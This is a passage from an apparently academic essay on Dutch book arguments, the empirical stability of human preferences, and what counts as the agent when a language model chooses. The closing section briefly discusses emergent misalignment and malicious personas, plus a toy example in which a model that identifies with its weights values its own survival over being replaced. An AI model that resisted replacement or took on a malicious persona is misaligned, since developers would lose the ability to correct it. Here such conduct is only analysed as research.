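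The man who took LSQ does face a sure loss. Suppose his credence that he can fly is 0.01 now and will be 0.99 in an hour. He would sell a $1 bet on flying for 1 cent and later buy it back for 99 cents, losing 98 cents whether or not he can fly. He could prevent this by becoming confident now that he can fly, but it would be far better to give his wallet to a friend so that he can't buy the bet back.

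If a sure loss doesn't show that the man on LSQ is irrational now, why should it show that the gardener is? Christopher Hitchcock suggested that a Dutch book counts only if the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. This condition may exclude the spaghetti case, since the bookmaker may need to remember what the woman has forgotten, but it doesn't exclude the LSQ case, because the man knows everything the bookmaker needs to know.

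Rachael Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection* (2009), distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. The bets against someone who plans not to conditionalize make her lose money in every possible world, even those where her credences are different, but the bets against someone who violates Reflection don't lose him money in some of the worlds where his credences are different. The man on LSQ has only self-doubt, since he correctly suspects that he will soon be unreasonable. Anna Mahtani replies in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* that Briggs's test wrongly classifies some other cases of self-doubt as incoherence.

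*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) separates Reflection from conditionalization in another way. Van Fraassen's argument assumes that the agent is infallible about certain matters. Without that assumption, an agent who violates Reflection but conditionalizes doesn't face a sure loss, while an agent who fails to conditionalize still faces one.

Van Fraassen later stopped relying on Dutch books. Van Fraassen (1995) generalises Reflection and responds to cases like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgment. Spohn (2023) reports that philosophers now know the principle to hold only under restrictions. Maher's alternative seems close to the truth. He holds that it can be reasonable to expect a change that violates Reflection, but that under suitable conditions it is irrational to bring one about. The drinker can be faulted because he could have stopped,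 but a man who wakes to find that someone has drugged him has done nothing wrong.

### Does a loss spread over time show irrationality?

The gardener can avoid Lewis's trap by looking ahead, as the professor did with the dean's first scheme. If she knows she will sell the bet on frost for 50 cents when the sky is clear, the bet is now worth only 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 60 = 55 cents to her, so she won't pay 60.

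But a bookmaker can adapt, as the dean did, by asking for the payment first. Suppose the gardener already owns the bet on frost. If the sky is clear, the bookmaker will offer her 51 cents for it, but for 4 cents he will agree now not to make that offer. If she doesn't pay, she expects to accept the 51 cents when the sky is clear, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 51 + 0.5 × 60 = 55.5 cents to her. If she pays, she has a bet worth 60 cents minus the 4 cents she paid, or 56 cents. So she pays 4 cents to keep a bet that she could have kept for free by turning down the later offer. A gardener who planned to conditionalize would have turned down that offer and kept her 4 cents.

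In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, Levi (2002) objects to such a series of bets for the same reason he objects to the professor's trades, which is that the agent can only predict her later choices. But he accepts Dutch book arguments when all the bets are offered at once. Rabinowicz replies in *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books* that simultaneous bets are no different, because a competent agent loses money on those too only if she decides them one by one.

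Levi's objection is weaker against a plan than against a change of mind. If the gardener has a plan, she has already decided what to believe if the sky is clear, and that decision conflicts with her present credence in frost given a clear sky. She holds both attitudes tonight, so even Hedden, who rejects requirements that relate a person's attitudes at different times, could agree that something is wrong with the combination. If she has no plan and wakes up with a different opinion, the bookmaker can profit only by luck. A critic would then have to argue that her new opinion doesn't fit her evidence, or that what she believed the night before should constrain what she believes now.

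## How stable are human preferences?

The professor with cyclic preferences loses money only if those preferences last through his meeting with the dean, or if he expects them to. A graduate choosing a career has to rely on her preferences for decades. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people's choices are consistent within a single sitting, whether people make similar choices months or years later, and whether they can predict how their preferences will change.

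### The Allais choices

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky published a version of Allais's puzzle with smaller sums than his millions. They gave two hypothetical choices to 72 people in Israel, where a typical family then earned about 3,000 Israeli pounds a month.

| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option | Chose the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 82% |
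| 2 | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 17% |

Let the utility of nothing be 0. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers the safer option in problem 1 must have

u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400)

Subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500), which is also the condition for preferring the safer option in problem 2. Anyone who prefers the safer option in one problem and the riskier option in the other therefore violates independence, however much she values money. Kahneman and Tversky reported that 61% of their respondents made the majority choice in both problems. They could still rank all four gambles in a consistent order, so they need not violate transitivity.

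Pavlo Blavatskyy and two colleagues reviewed 81 experiments and found the pattern mostly in those with large, hypothetical payoffs. In some designs, people tended to make the opposite switch.

It is also unclear whether people who make these choices regard them as mistakes. Savage admitted that he was drawn to the Allais choices himself but changed his mind after rewriting the gambles as a lottery with numbered tickets. When Slovic and Tversky gave students written arguments for and against the axiom in the 1970s, most of those who had violated it kept their choices. More recently, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck had people select the axioms they wanted their decisions to follow. Many who then broke one of those axioms revised their choices once they saw the conflict.

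### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets such as these:

- The safer bet: a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1.
- The long shot: an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50.

In one study, 173 students were shown pairs of bets, each made up of a safer bet and a long shot. In one pair, both bets were worth about $3.85 on average. The students chose a bet from each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

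A trader could exploit this preference reversal. Suppose a student prices the long shot at $5 and the safer bet at $3.80, and will trade at those prices. The trader sells her the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and then buys the safer bet back for $3.80. She now has no bet and is $1.20 poorer.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' methods had caused the reversals. In 1979 they listed possible explanations, including imaginary stakes, indifference, confusion, and a habit of asking high prices when selling, and designed experiments to rule out as many as they could. People who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time without real incentives and 70% of the time with them. People who chose the long shot priced the safer bet higher only about one time in eight.

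Reversals don't prove that people have cyclic preferences, because naming a price is a different task from choosing. Later critics also pointed out that Grether and Plott's pricing method gives people a reason to answer honestly only if their preferences satisfy independence. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman avoided this problem with a different payment scheme, and had people compare each bet with a fixed sum of money as well as with the other bet. Only about a tenth of the reversals were cycles. Most came from people overpricing the long shot, probably because answering in dollars drew their attention to the $16. A theorist who wants the student's utility function must decide which of her two answers to use.

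### Does any utility function fit?

A person can violate independence and still have a complete and transitive ordering. Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested for such an ordering in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013). They gave 25 budget problems each to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each problem, a person divided a budget between points in two accounts, x and y, at prices that varied between problems. Each account was equally likely to be the one that paid out, at €0.25 a point, and the computer picked one problem to pay for real.

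Suppose a participant has a budget of 100 in each of two problems. In the first, a point in x costs 1 and a point in y costs 2. In the second, the prices are swapped. She chooses allocation A in the first problem and B in the second.

| Allocation | Cost in the first problem | Cost in the second problem |
|---|---|---|
| A: 30 points in x and 35 in y | 100 (chosen) | 95 |
| B: 40 points in x and 20 in y | 80 | 100 (chosen) |

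When she chose A, she could have bought B and had 20 left to spend on more points. When she chose B, she could have bought A with 5 left over. If she always wants more points, her first choice implies that she prefers A to B and her second implies that she prefers B to A, so no utility function fits both choices.

The economist Sydney Afriat proposed an index of how serious such a conflict is. We count a choice as evidence against a rejected allocation only if that allocation would have cost no more than some fraction e of the budget. If e is 0.9, her first choice still counts against B, which cost 80. But her second no longer counts against A, which cost 95, so the conflict disappears. It reappears when e reaches 0.95, so that is her index. Someone whose choices never conflict has an index of 1.

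In Choi and colleagues' 2014 version, the index averaged about 0.88. Consistency was higher among younger people and those with more education or higher incomes. Among people with similar incomes, education and occupations, an index one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. Consistency may help people accumulate wealth, but managing wealth may also give them practice at this kind of problem.

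A high score doesn't guarantee sensible choices. Someone who put every point in account x would score 1, even if points in y were half the price and just as likely to pay. A low score is also ambiguous because, as Choi and colleagues note, a person may miscalculate, use a simple rule that leads to conflicting choices, or have preferences that depend on something that changes between problems. So even this test of consistency at one time assumes that preferences stay the same across 25 screens.

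### What a repeated test measures

To study longer periods, researchers usually give people the same test twice and report the correlation between their scores. The correlation can be 1 even if everyone has changed. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo rate their willingness to take risks at 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, and two years later at 1, 3 and 5. The correlation is 1 because they have kept their order and spacing, but each has become more cautious. If their later ratings were instead 7, 3 and 5, the average would still be 5, but the correlation would be −0.5. Neither a stable average nor a high correlation therefore shows that each person's preferences stayed the same.

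A low correlation may also reflect a poor test. Suppose each score is a person's true preference plus random noise, which is independent each time. If nobody's preference changes, the expected correlation between the two tests is

V / (V + N)

where V is how much true preferences vary between people and N is the variance of the noise. If N is three times V, the correlation will be only 0.25. Noise of this kind lowers the correlation equally whether the second test comes after a week or after ten years. Real change usually lowers it more as time passes, so researchers can separate the two by retesting people after several different intervals.

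A person with fixed preferences may also choose differently because her circumstances have changed. Suppose her utility is the logarithm of her total wealth, and she can take $50 or a 50-50 gamble on $120 or nothing. If she has $100, taking the $50 leaves her with $150, while the gamble is as good to her as having √(220 × 100), or about $148, so she takes the $50. If she has $200, the figures are $250 and about $253, so she gambles.

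### Risk preferences over time

The largest collection of this evidence is *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* of measures of risk preference, by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025). It combines data on 579,114 people and 358 measures, and divides the measures into three kinds. The table gives its estimates of reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't random noise.

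| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described willingness | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 |
| Frequency of risky activities | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 |
| Behavioural task | Choosing between lotteries | 0.25 |

Behavioural tasks, which economists have traditionally relied on, were the least reliable measures. With a reliability of 0.25, a person whose attitude to risk never changed could still get a very different score each time. Correlations between repeated measurements also fell over longer intervals, especially for the two kinds of self-report, so some preferences or habits seem to change. People's ratings of their own willingness to take risks were most stable in middle age.

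Different measures often disagreed about the same person. The average correlation between measures was 0.17, and it was about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. Bagaïni and colleagues found little sign that unreliability was the main reason. But a rough calculation from their averages suggests that noise could explain much of the disagreement among behavioural tasks, though not their disagreement with what people say about themselves. If two tests measure the same thing with independent noise, the highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For two behavioural tasks this is 0.25, not far above the observed 0.20. For a behavioural task and a self-description it is about 0.39, far above the observed 0.1 or less.

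Renato Frey and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2017, when they gave 39 measures of risk preference to 1,507 adults. A general factor, based mainly on self-descriptions and very little on behavioural tasks, was highly stable among the 109 people they retested after six months. *Are risk preferences stable?* compared a real-money experiment with survey questions about imaginary gambles, and found that most people's risk preferences differed between the two.

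### Patience, trust and generosity

Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, reviewed earlier experiments and added their own from rural Paraguay. In earlier studies with at least 100 people, correlations over time ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 for risk preferences and from 0.09 to 0.68 for patience. The only study of social preferences of that size found correlations of 0.12 to 0.28. These ranges may overstate stability, since researchers who find no correlation are less likely to write up their results or get them published.

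The Paraguayan results varied a great deal by type of question:

| Measure | Years | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical choices between gambles | 2007 and 2009 | 49 | −0.06 |
| Extra money needed to wait a month | 2007 and 2009 | 49 | 0.43 |
| Amount given to an anonymous villager | 2007 and 2009 | 41 | −0.11 |
| Share of villagers one trusts | 2007 and 2009 | 49 | 0.53 |
| Share of villagers one trusts | 2002 and 2010 | 39 | 0.44 |

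The samples are small, and many people seem to have misunderstood the gambles. In 2009, 27% preferred a certain 50,000 guaraníes to an equal chance of 50,000 or 100,000, although the gamble couldn't pay less. If another 27% picked the better option by luck, over half didn't understand the question. But removing those who chose the worse option didn't raise the correlation much. Changes in income, illness and theft didn't explain the changes in people's choices.

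Trust was the most stable measure, but it may not be a preference. Someone who says she trusts half her village may be reporting a belief about how her neighbours behave. Chuang and Schechter acknowledge this but still treat trust as partly a preference.

Studies of better-educated people find more stable preferences. *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* (2013) reports high reliability and remarkable stability over time. According to Chuang and Schechter's review, its sample was 53 Dutch students, whose answers five to ten weeks apart correlated at 0.36 to 0.68 for risk and 0.61 to 0.68 for patience.

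Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, studied people who came to a Boston centre for free tax help. In 2007 and again in 2008, visitors made 22 choices between $50 and a smaller sum paid sooner, and one in ten received what they had chosen. As a group, they chose almost identically in both years. About 55% preferred $35 now to $50 in a month, but only about 40% preferred $35 in six months to $50 in seven. This suggests that a tendency towards time inconsistency can be stable, as it was for the agent who discounted hyperbolically.

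Individuals' choices were less stable than the group's. Among the 203 people with usable answers in both years, 73% of choices were the same, and the correlation between the two years' choices was 0.46. Changes in income, employment or family size did little to predict whose choices would change. An economist could safely use the 2007 results to forecast the group's choices in 2008, but forecasts for individual visitors would often be wrong.

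Preferences may change in the short term even when their average looks stable. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) describes daily measurements from 2,266 people. Their patience and risk aversion varied from day to day with changes in COVID-19 hospitalisations in 2020, although group averages appeared stable between waves of the survey. The news may have changed their preferences, or only their expectations about when they would need money.

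### Can people foresee their own changes?

In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported an "end of history illusion", based on studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some people described how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. People of every age predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. In another study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see a concert now by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

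If people do underestimate how much their preferences will change, they are also more vulnerable to the Upfront Money Pump, which works on anyone who expects their cyclic preferences to last.

The two groups in these studies contained different people, and those who looked back may have exaggerated how much they had changed. For personality, Quoidbach and his colleagues compared the predictions with a panel study that had tested the same adults about ten years apart. Those adults had changed more than people predicted.

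The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out a statistical problem that this check doesn't remove. Suppose a woman rates her love of adventure at 5, and thinks that in ten years it is equally likely to be 3 or 7. If she has to give one number, her best prediction is 5, which implies no change, even though she is sure her rating will change by 2. A researcher who compares the size of predicted and actual changes will find that she underestimated, even if her probabilities were exactly right. Researchers could avoid this by asking for the probability of each possible rating. The concert study is less exposed to the problem, because someone who thinks she may tire of a band should offer less for a distant concert. But that study has a different weakness, because a band that was popular ten years ago may have become worse.

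Purchases provide evidence that doesn't depend on memory. Michael Conlin and two colleagues studied catalogue orders for winter clothing and found that customers were more likely to return items they had ordered on colder days. A drop of 30°F on the day of the order made a return about 4% more likely. These customers seem to have expected their wish for a warm coat to last longer than it did, though the effect is small.

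### What a change of plan can prove

In a revision experiment, people plan a choice and then get a chance to change it when the time comes. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week, and about 50% chose a healthy one. A week later, the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again, and only about 20% chose a healthy snack. Many economists took this as evidence of time inconsistency, in which a person changes her plan without learning anything new.

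*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that people with consistent preferences could produce the same result. In an example adapted from the paper, each person has a 20% chance of feeling gorged on the day and craving something healthy, and nobody knows in advance how they will feel. The table gives the utility of an unhealthy snack minus that of a healthy one.

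| People | If gorged (20%) | If not (80%) | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the group | −5 | 1 | −0.2 |
| The other half | −3 | 1 | 0.2 |

The first half choose the healthy snack in advance and the other half choose the unhealthy one. On the day, only the 20% who feel gorged want the healthy snack. Four times as many people switch to the unhealthy snack as to the healthy one. They switch because they have learned how they feel, and everyone has maximised the same utility function throughout.

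Strack and Taubinsky prove that this problem is general. Suppose a person's options lie on a single scale, with one best point and less attractive options on either side, and the researcher has observed how she ranks all of them in advance. Then her choices can rule out consistent expected-utility maximisation only if she prefers one option to another in advance and is certain to reverse that preference later. Experiments rarely find reversals that are certain.

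Measuring the degree of inconsistency is just as difficult. In another of their examples, a person plans to do half of a task in the first of two periods, but when the time comes does 45% on average. Economists often describe this with a number β, which multiplies the value of everything after the present. A β of 1 means the person gives the present no special weight, and a β below 1 means she favours it. Depending on what is assumed about when she learns how unpleasant the work will be, the same data imply values of β from 0.15 to 8.17.

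None of this shows that people are time-consistent. Researchers can measure inconsistency if they have a fixed standard of comparison, such as money far in the future that the person will value the same when planning and when choosing. Without such a standard, they can't tell a change of preference from a response to new information.

### Constructed, discovered or noisy?

Slovic, Lichtenstein and others concluded from preference reversals that people often have no ready-made ranking, and that when asked to value an unfamiliar bet, they construct a preference from whatever the question brings to mind. Plott replied in 1996 with the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have underlying preferences but need practice, feedback and real stakes to work out what they are. Random-utility models offer another explanation, in which a person has a stable utility function but random variation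 affects each choice.

| View | Same question again | Different question about the same options | With experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Similar answers if the cues are the same | Answers differ in a predictable direction | Answers follow new cues |
| Discovered | Answers vary at first, then settle | Answers differ at first, then agree | Inconsistency fades |
| Stable with noise | Answers vary at random | Same underlying ranking | Noise may fall |

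Preference reversals fit the constructed view well. So does an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, who asked MBA students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. When the students then bid for the products, those with high digits bid far more than those with low digits, but nearly everyone bid more for the better of two wines. An arbitrary starting point can therefore lead to an orderly set of choices, so a high score on Afriat's index doesn't show that a person had those preferences before the experiment. Later researchers have found much weaker effects from arbitrary numbers.

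Studies of people with market experience give Plott some support. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded against people who reversed their preferences, as in the example with the two bets, and most of these people stopped reversing them after losing money a few times. John List gave collectors at a sports-card show one of two items of similar value and let them exchange it for the other. About half should have wanted to trade, but only about a fifth of ordinary collectors did, compared with nearly half of professional dealers. The dealers may have been unusual to begin with, although List later found that giving people trading experience also made them more willing to exchange.

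However, experience may change people's choices without revealing their preferences. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that people in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. A person who learns to copy the market price will look more consistent, whether or not she has learned what the item is worth to her.

Noise explains some of the instability. People who face the same pair of gambles twice within an hour or so commonly change their choice about a quarter of the time. Someone with a stable preference who chose against it 15% of the time would switch about that often, since her two choices would differ with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.26. According to *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), noise can also look like a preference, because in most tests someone who chooses at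 random appears to seek risk.

But random errors around expected utility can't easily explain Kahneman and Tversky's result. The safer option's advantage in expected utility is the same in both of their problems, 0.34u(2,400) − 0.33u(2,500). If errors depend only on the size of that advantage, the same share of people should choose the safer option each time. Instead, 82% chose it in one problem and 17% in the other. Preference reversals are weaker evidence against random errors. If most people truly prefer the long shot, then many choices of the safer bet are mistakes, and we would expect the people who made them to price the long shot higher.

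Meier and Sprenger tested how much of their Boston results random error could explain. They simulated people who all had the same fixed preferences and made random errors. With errors as large as their model had estimated, the correlation between years was only 0.09, compared with 0.46 among the real participants. Smaller errors, close to those in other studies, gave a correlation of 0.45, but more than 99% of the simulated people then switched back and forth as the sooner payment shrank, compared with 14% of the real participants. The real participants seem to have differed in patience and answered consistently within a sitting, perhaps by choosing a rough cut-off and applying it down the list. They could have worked out a new cut-off each year from a fairly stable degree of patience.

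Preferences may also be more stable when the choice is familiar. Smoking was the most stable measure in Bagaïni and colleagues' review, with a reliability of 0.91, compared with 0.33 for investment tasks. This fits the discovered view, since a smoker has had thousands of chances to find out whether she likes cigarettes. But she may also be addicted, in which case her behaviour could stay the same for years after she came to prefer not smoking.

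## Which thing is the agent when a language model decides?

Researchers who retest someone's preferences after a year know they are questioning the same person, but anyone who questions a language model twice has to decide what counts as the same agent.

### How a language model runs

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict vast amounts of text, then adjust them so that it responds as a helpful assistant. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights.

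A company offers the model to the public by loading identical copies of the weights onto many machines, each of which handles many conversations at once. In each conversation, the model works from a context, which contains the developer's instructions and everything the user and the model have written so far. It picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats. The weights stay the same throughout, so one conversation affects another only if separate software saves notes from the first and adds them to the context of the second.

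An instance is one running process that works on one conversation or task. A persona is a stable pattern of traits and values that a model displays. The same weights can produce text in the manner of a doctor, a pirate or a villain, but developers train the model to display the persona of a helpful assistant by default.

### Why the choice of unit matters

Suppose engineers delete every copy of a checkpoint, shut down its instances, and give the same work to a different model. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) defines five things that a model's "I" could refer to, and the deletion affects each one differently.

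| What the agent is | Effect of the deletion |
|---|---|
| Its weights | It ends |
| One running process | It ends |
| Its model family | It loses one member |
| Its goal | No loss, if the new model pursues the same goal |
| Its preferences | No loss, if the new model has the same preferences |

Suppose the agent values its survival at 10 and its end at 0, and gives 1 extra point to having a better model do the work. If the agent is the weights, keeping the checkpoint is worth 10 and replacing it is worth 1. If the agent is the goal, replacing the checkpoint is worth 11, because the goal survives and the work improves. The best choice depends on which thing the agent is, even when the preferences and the facts are the same.

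An agent may not care about its own survival, but an observer still has to decide which choices belong to a single agent. Suppose the woman who preferred neither her Lisbon offer nor her Oslo offer lets a language model handle her correspondence. In one conversation it swaps Lisbon for Oslo, and in another, with no record of the first, it swaps Oslo for Lisbon less €100. Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down would have prevented the second swap, but following it requires a memory of the first. If the model is the agent, it lost €100 for nothing, but if each conversation is a separate agent, neither acted against its own preferences.

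### Weights and machines

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed the most detailed list of candidates for the agent. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes what we talk to as a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether it has a mind. An observer who only wants to summarise its choices can leave that question open too.

The weights are the simplest candidate for the agent. They are what developers train, and identical copies give the same probabilities for the same context. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes three objections from Chalmers. First, a model is an abstract function that could exist without anyone running it. Second, it doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the thing we talk to seems to. Third, it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires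 fits it.

The first objection is easy to avoid by talking about the model as it runs on actual machines. The third is more serious for expected-utility theory. Varied behaviour can come from a single preference, as when an assistant that wants to do what users ask writes a poem for one person and a contract for another. But the same weights can produce a persona that tries to harm the user, and it is hard to see what stable desire would explain both that persona and the helpful assistant.

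Another candidate is the physical instance, a particular piece of hardware running the model for a time. Like a human brain, it is a concrete thing with a location. However, a company may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, so a single conversation would involve three agents even though its messages seem to belong together. The machine in Texas is also handling many unrelated conversations, and its behaviour across them may be as varied as the model's.

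### Conversations and threads

A virtual instance is the model running on one conversation, regardless of which machines do the computing. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a discussion of Chalmers's paper, compares a virtual instance to an online shopping cart. Computers around the world may store and update the cart, but it is still one cart, and the shopper can rely on finding the same items in it.

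The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the apparent continuity is an illusion. He sees each step in a conversation as a separate event, connected to the previous one only by the transcript and the similarity of the weights. That is much less than the memories, intentions and character traits that connect a person's present to her past on views like Parfit's.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch has overlooked what happens inside the model. For each token, the model computes and stores two lists of numbers at many points in its network. One is a key, which acts as an index, and the other is a value, which holds information. At a later token, the model computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. Beckmann and Butlin call these links attention streams. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than the leading models, the 101st token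 draws on 64,000 of them.

Some streams seem to carry something like an intention. When researchers asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote the first word of the line. The streams carried this representation forward, and it influenced the choice of words until the line ended in "rabbit".

This shows that the steps are more closely connected than Birch suggests. But if a conversation moves to another server, the company usually doesn't send the stored keys and values. The new server recomputes them from the transcript, using the same weights, and gets almost exactly the same numbers. The transcript and weights therefore determine almost everything in the streams. The streams do add causal links between the steps. Whether these links are enough for a persisting agent depends on whether causal links matter in themselves,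 as Podgorski thought they did for human reasoning.

It is also hard to treat the virtual instance as the agent when a service switches models mid-conversation, perhaps to send a hard question to a more capable one. Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances, each continuing the conversation from the one before. A thread lasts through the switch, as the user would expect.

Beckmann and Butlin argue that switching from one model to another brings a new mind. The second model can't use the first one's keys and values, so it has to compute its own from the transcript. If the switch came after "His hunger", the first model's intention to end the line with "rabbit" would be lost, and the new model might aim for "habit" instead. Anything else the first model had planned but not written down could be lost in the same way.

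For an observer interested in preferences, a single utility function may describe the whole thread well enough to predict its choices if both models would rank the user's options the same way. Otherwise, the thread's preferences change at the switch, even though no new information has arrived.

### Personas and characters

A model's activity at any point in its network is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found directions in this space, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Shifting the activity along one of these directions strengthens the trait in almost any context.

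Persona vectors help explain a surprising result called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The narrow training seems to have pushed the model towards a malicious persona that its weights could already produce.

Christina Lu and colleagues mapped these personas by having three models play 275 characters, from analyst to ghost. Four dimensions explained 70% of the variation between characters in one model, but it took 19 in another. The main dimension ran from characters that resemble the usual assistant to fantastical ones. In one conversation, repeated questions about the model's experience gradually moved it away from the assistant end until it claimed to be conscious. When the researchers held its activity near that end, it stopped making such claims.

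Oscar Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model favours a task. Under the default assistant persona, activity along this direction was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but under a malicious persona it was strong for phishing. The same direction seems to represent whatever the current persona prefers, which is a reason to assign the utility function to the persona rather than to the weights.

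Beckmann and Butlin suggest two ways to do this:

- On the instance-persona view, an agent is the part of one conversation in which one persona is active. If the persona changes, a new agent takes over.
- On the model-persona view, an agent is whatever in the running model produces a given persona. The helpful assistant is then one agent, present in many conversations at once.

The instance-persona view gives each agent coherent preferences, but it oddly implies that a new persona begins with access to another agent's plans and beliefs, because it can still draw on the attention keys and values from before the change. People usually keep their identity when their character changes. The railway worker Phineas Gage had a very different character after an iron rod passed through his brain, but most of us would say that he survived with a new personality.

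The model-persona view fits another intuition. If a user becomes attached to a persona, loses her account, and later brings out the same persona in a new conversation, it seems natural to say that she has found it again. But the two conversations share no memories, and two instances of one persona may hold contradictory beliefs because users have told them different things. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to one person holding different beliefs at different times. The comparison helps less when the instances act at the same time, since each may undo the other's work.

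This view also requires personas to have natural boundaries, and the evidence for these is promising but thin. Beckmann and Butlin are most confident about the assistant, and think there is some evidence for a malicious persona and for one that claims to be conscious. In a small experiment, they edited a model's stored keys and values after it had started to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine". It then called itself a "language model" in all ten replies. So a persona lasts partly because the model draws on its own earlier activity, at least in the one model they tested.

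*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) also attributes minds to characters, but locates them in the conversation between the user and the model. It starts from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to predict what it does. When Roberta plays a queen in Dungeons & Dragons, we don't need to attribute a mind to the queen. Doing so would help us predict the game, but we can predict it at least as well from Roberta's own mind, including what she will do if someone breaks the rules.

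Keeling and Street argue that there is no underlying person playing a language model's character. Several models may help produce the character, and without it they don't behave like a person with a coherent psychology. The character is also more than the user's fantasy, because two users can predict what it will do and see who was right. Two castaways would have no way to settle a disagreement about what Wilson wants, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. The character can also survive a change of model, just as the role of the Dread Pirate Roberts passes from one man to the next in *The Princess Bride*.

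Keeling and Street don't try to prove interpretationism, so they claim only that minds of this kind are plausible. Their account is more convincing for a model in a chat than for one working on a long task with no user to help sustain the character.

However, two conversations can show the same character without being parts of a single agent that persists. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, points out that a human parody can be typical of Claude, and that Claude can write in a way that isn't. Similarly, someone who knows the guitarist David Gilmour's style may recognise it in a solo that another musician is playing.

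### Choosing where to draw the boundary

A larger candidate is the model family, meaning all the versions that a developer releases under one name. Like England in Parfit's example, a family can last while all its members change. An agent that identified with its family might see being replaced by a newer version as a kind of growth. But a new version can have different values from the previous one and may share none of its memories, so a single preference ordering may not fit both. The developer also decides which models belong to the family by choosing their names.

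In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Raymond Douglas, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that there are several coherent ways to draw the boundary around the agent, and that developers and users can partly choose between them. Loi lists their six options: weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, and a model with its tools and memory. A model doesn't have a body or a single stream of experience that would make one of these the obvious choice, so its view of itself depends largely on its training and on what people tell it. Douglas and colleagues gave models instructions describing different boundaries, and found that this could change their behaviour as much as giving them different goals.

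As Loi notes, getting a model to describe itself as a family doesn't make the family the agent. But if a system acts to preserve whatever it classes as itself, a developer who changes that classification changes what the system will protect. The character in Keeling and Street's account, by contrast, depends on which attributions best predict a conversation, so a developer can influence it only by changing how the system behaves.

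### Is there any single bearer?

Birch thinks there is no lasting agent behind the conversation, though he allows that a single step of processing might have mental states. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, is sceptical for a different reason. A chat service may combine a model with a database, search tools, safety filters and software that passes tasks between them. The user sees one name and one "I", but this unity may exist only in the interface. Before asking whether "the AI" is afraid of being shut down, we should ask which physical process the words refer to, when it begins and ends, and which part of it is supposed to be afraid.

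Khadangi is mainly concerned with consciousness. Models learn to write in the first person from people who have experiences, so fluent talk about fear is poor evidence that anything feels it. But expected-utility theory could describe a chat service that feels nothing, as long as its choices fit a single ranking of options. The sceptics are right, though, that someone must specify the system before looking for its preferences. Otherwise, an observer can make any model look consistent by counting its answers as one agent's when they agree and as several agents' when they conflict.

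One could instead accept several agents at once. Hedden reached a similar conclusion about patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, for whom the most useful choice of unit depended on what one wanted to predict. A company choosing which model to buy can treat the weights as the agent, while a user in a long negotiation should probably treat the conversation thread that way.

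### Measuring whether an agent stays the same

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, propose five measures for agents built from language models, meaning models with added memory, tools and instructions:

- Identifiability: how often separate runs from the same instructions describe themselves in the same way.
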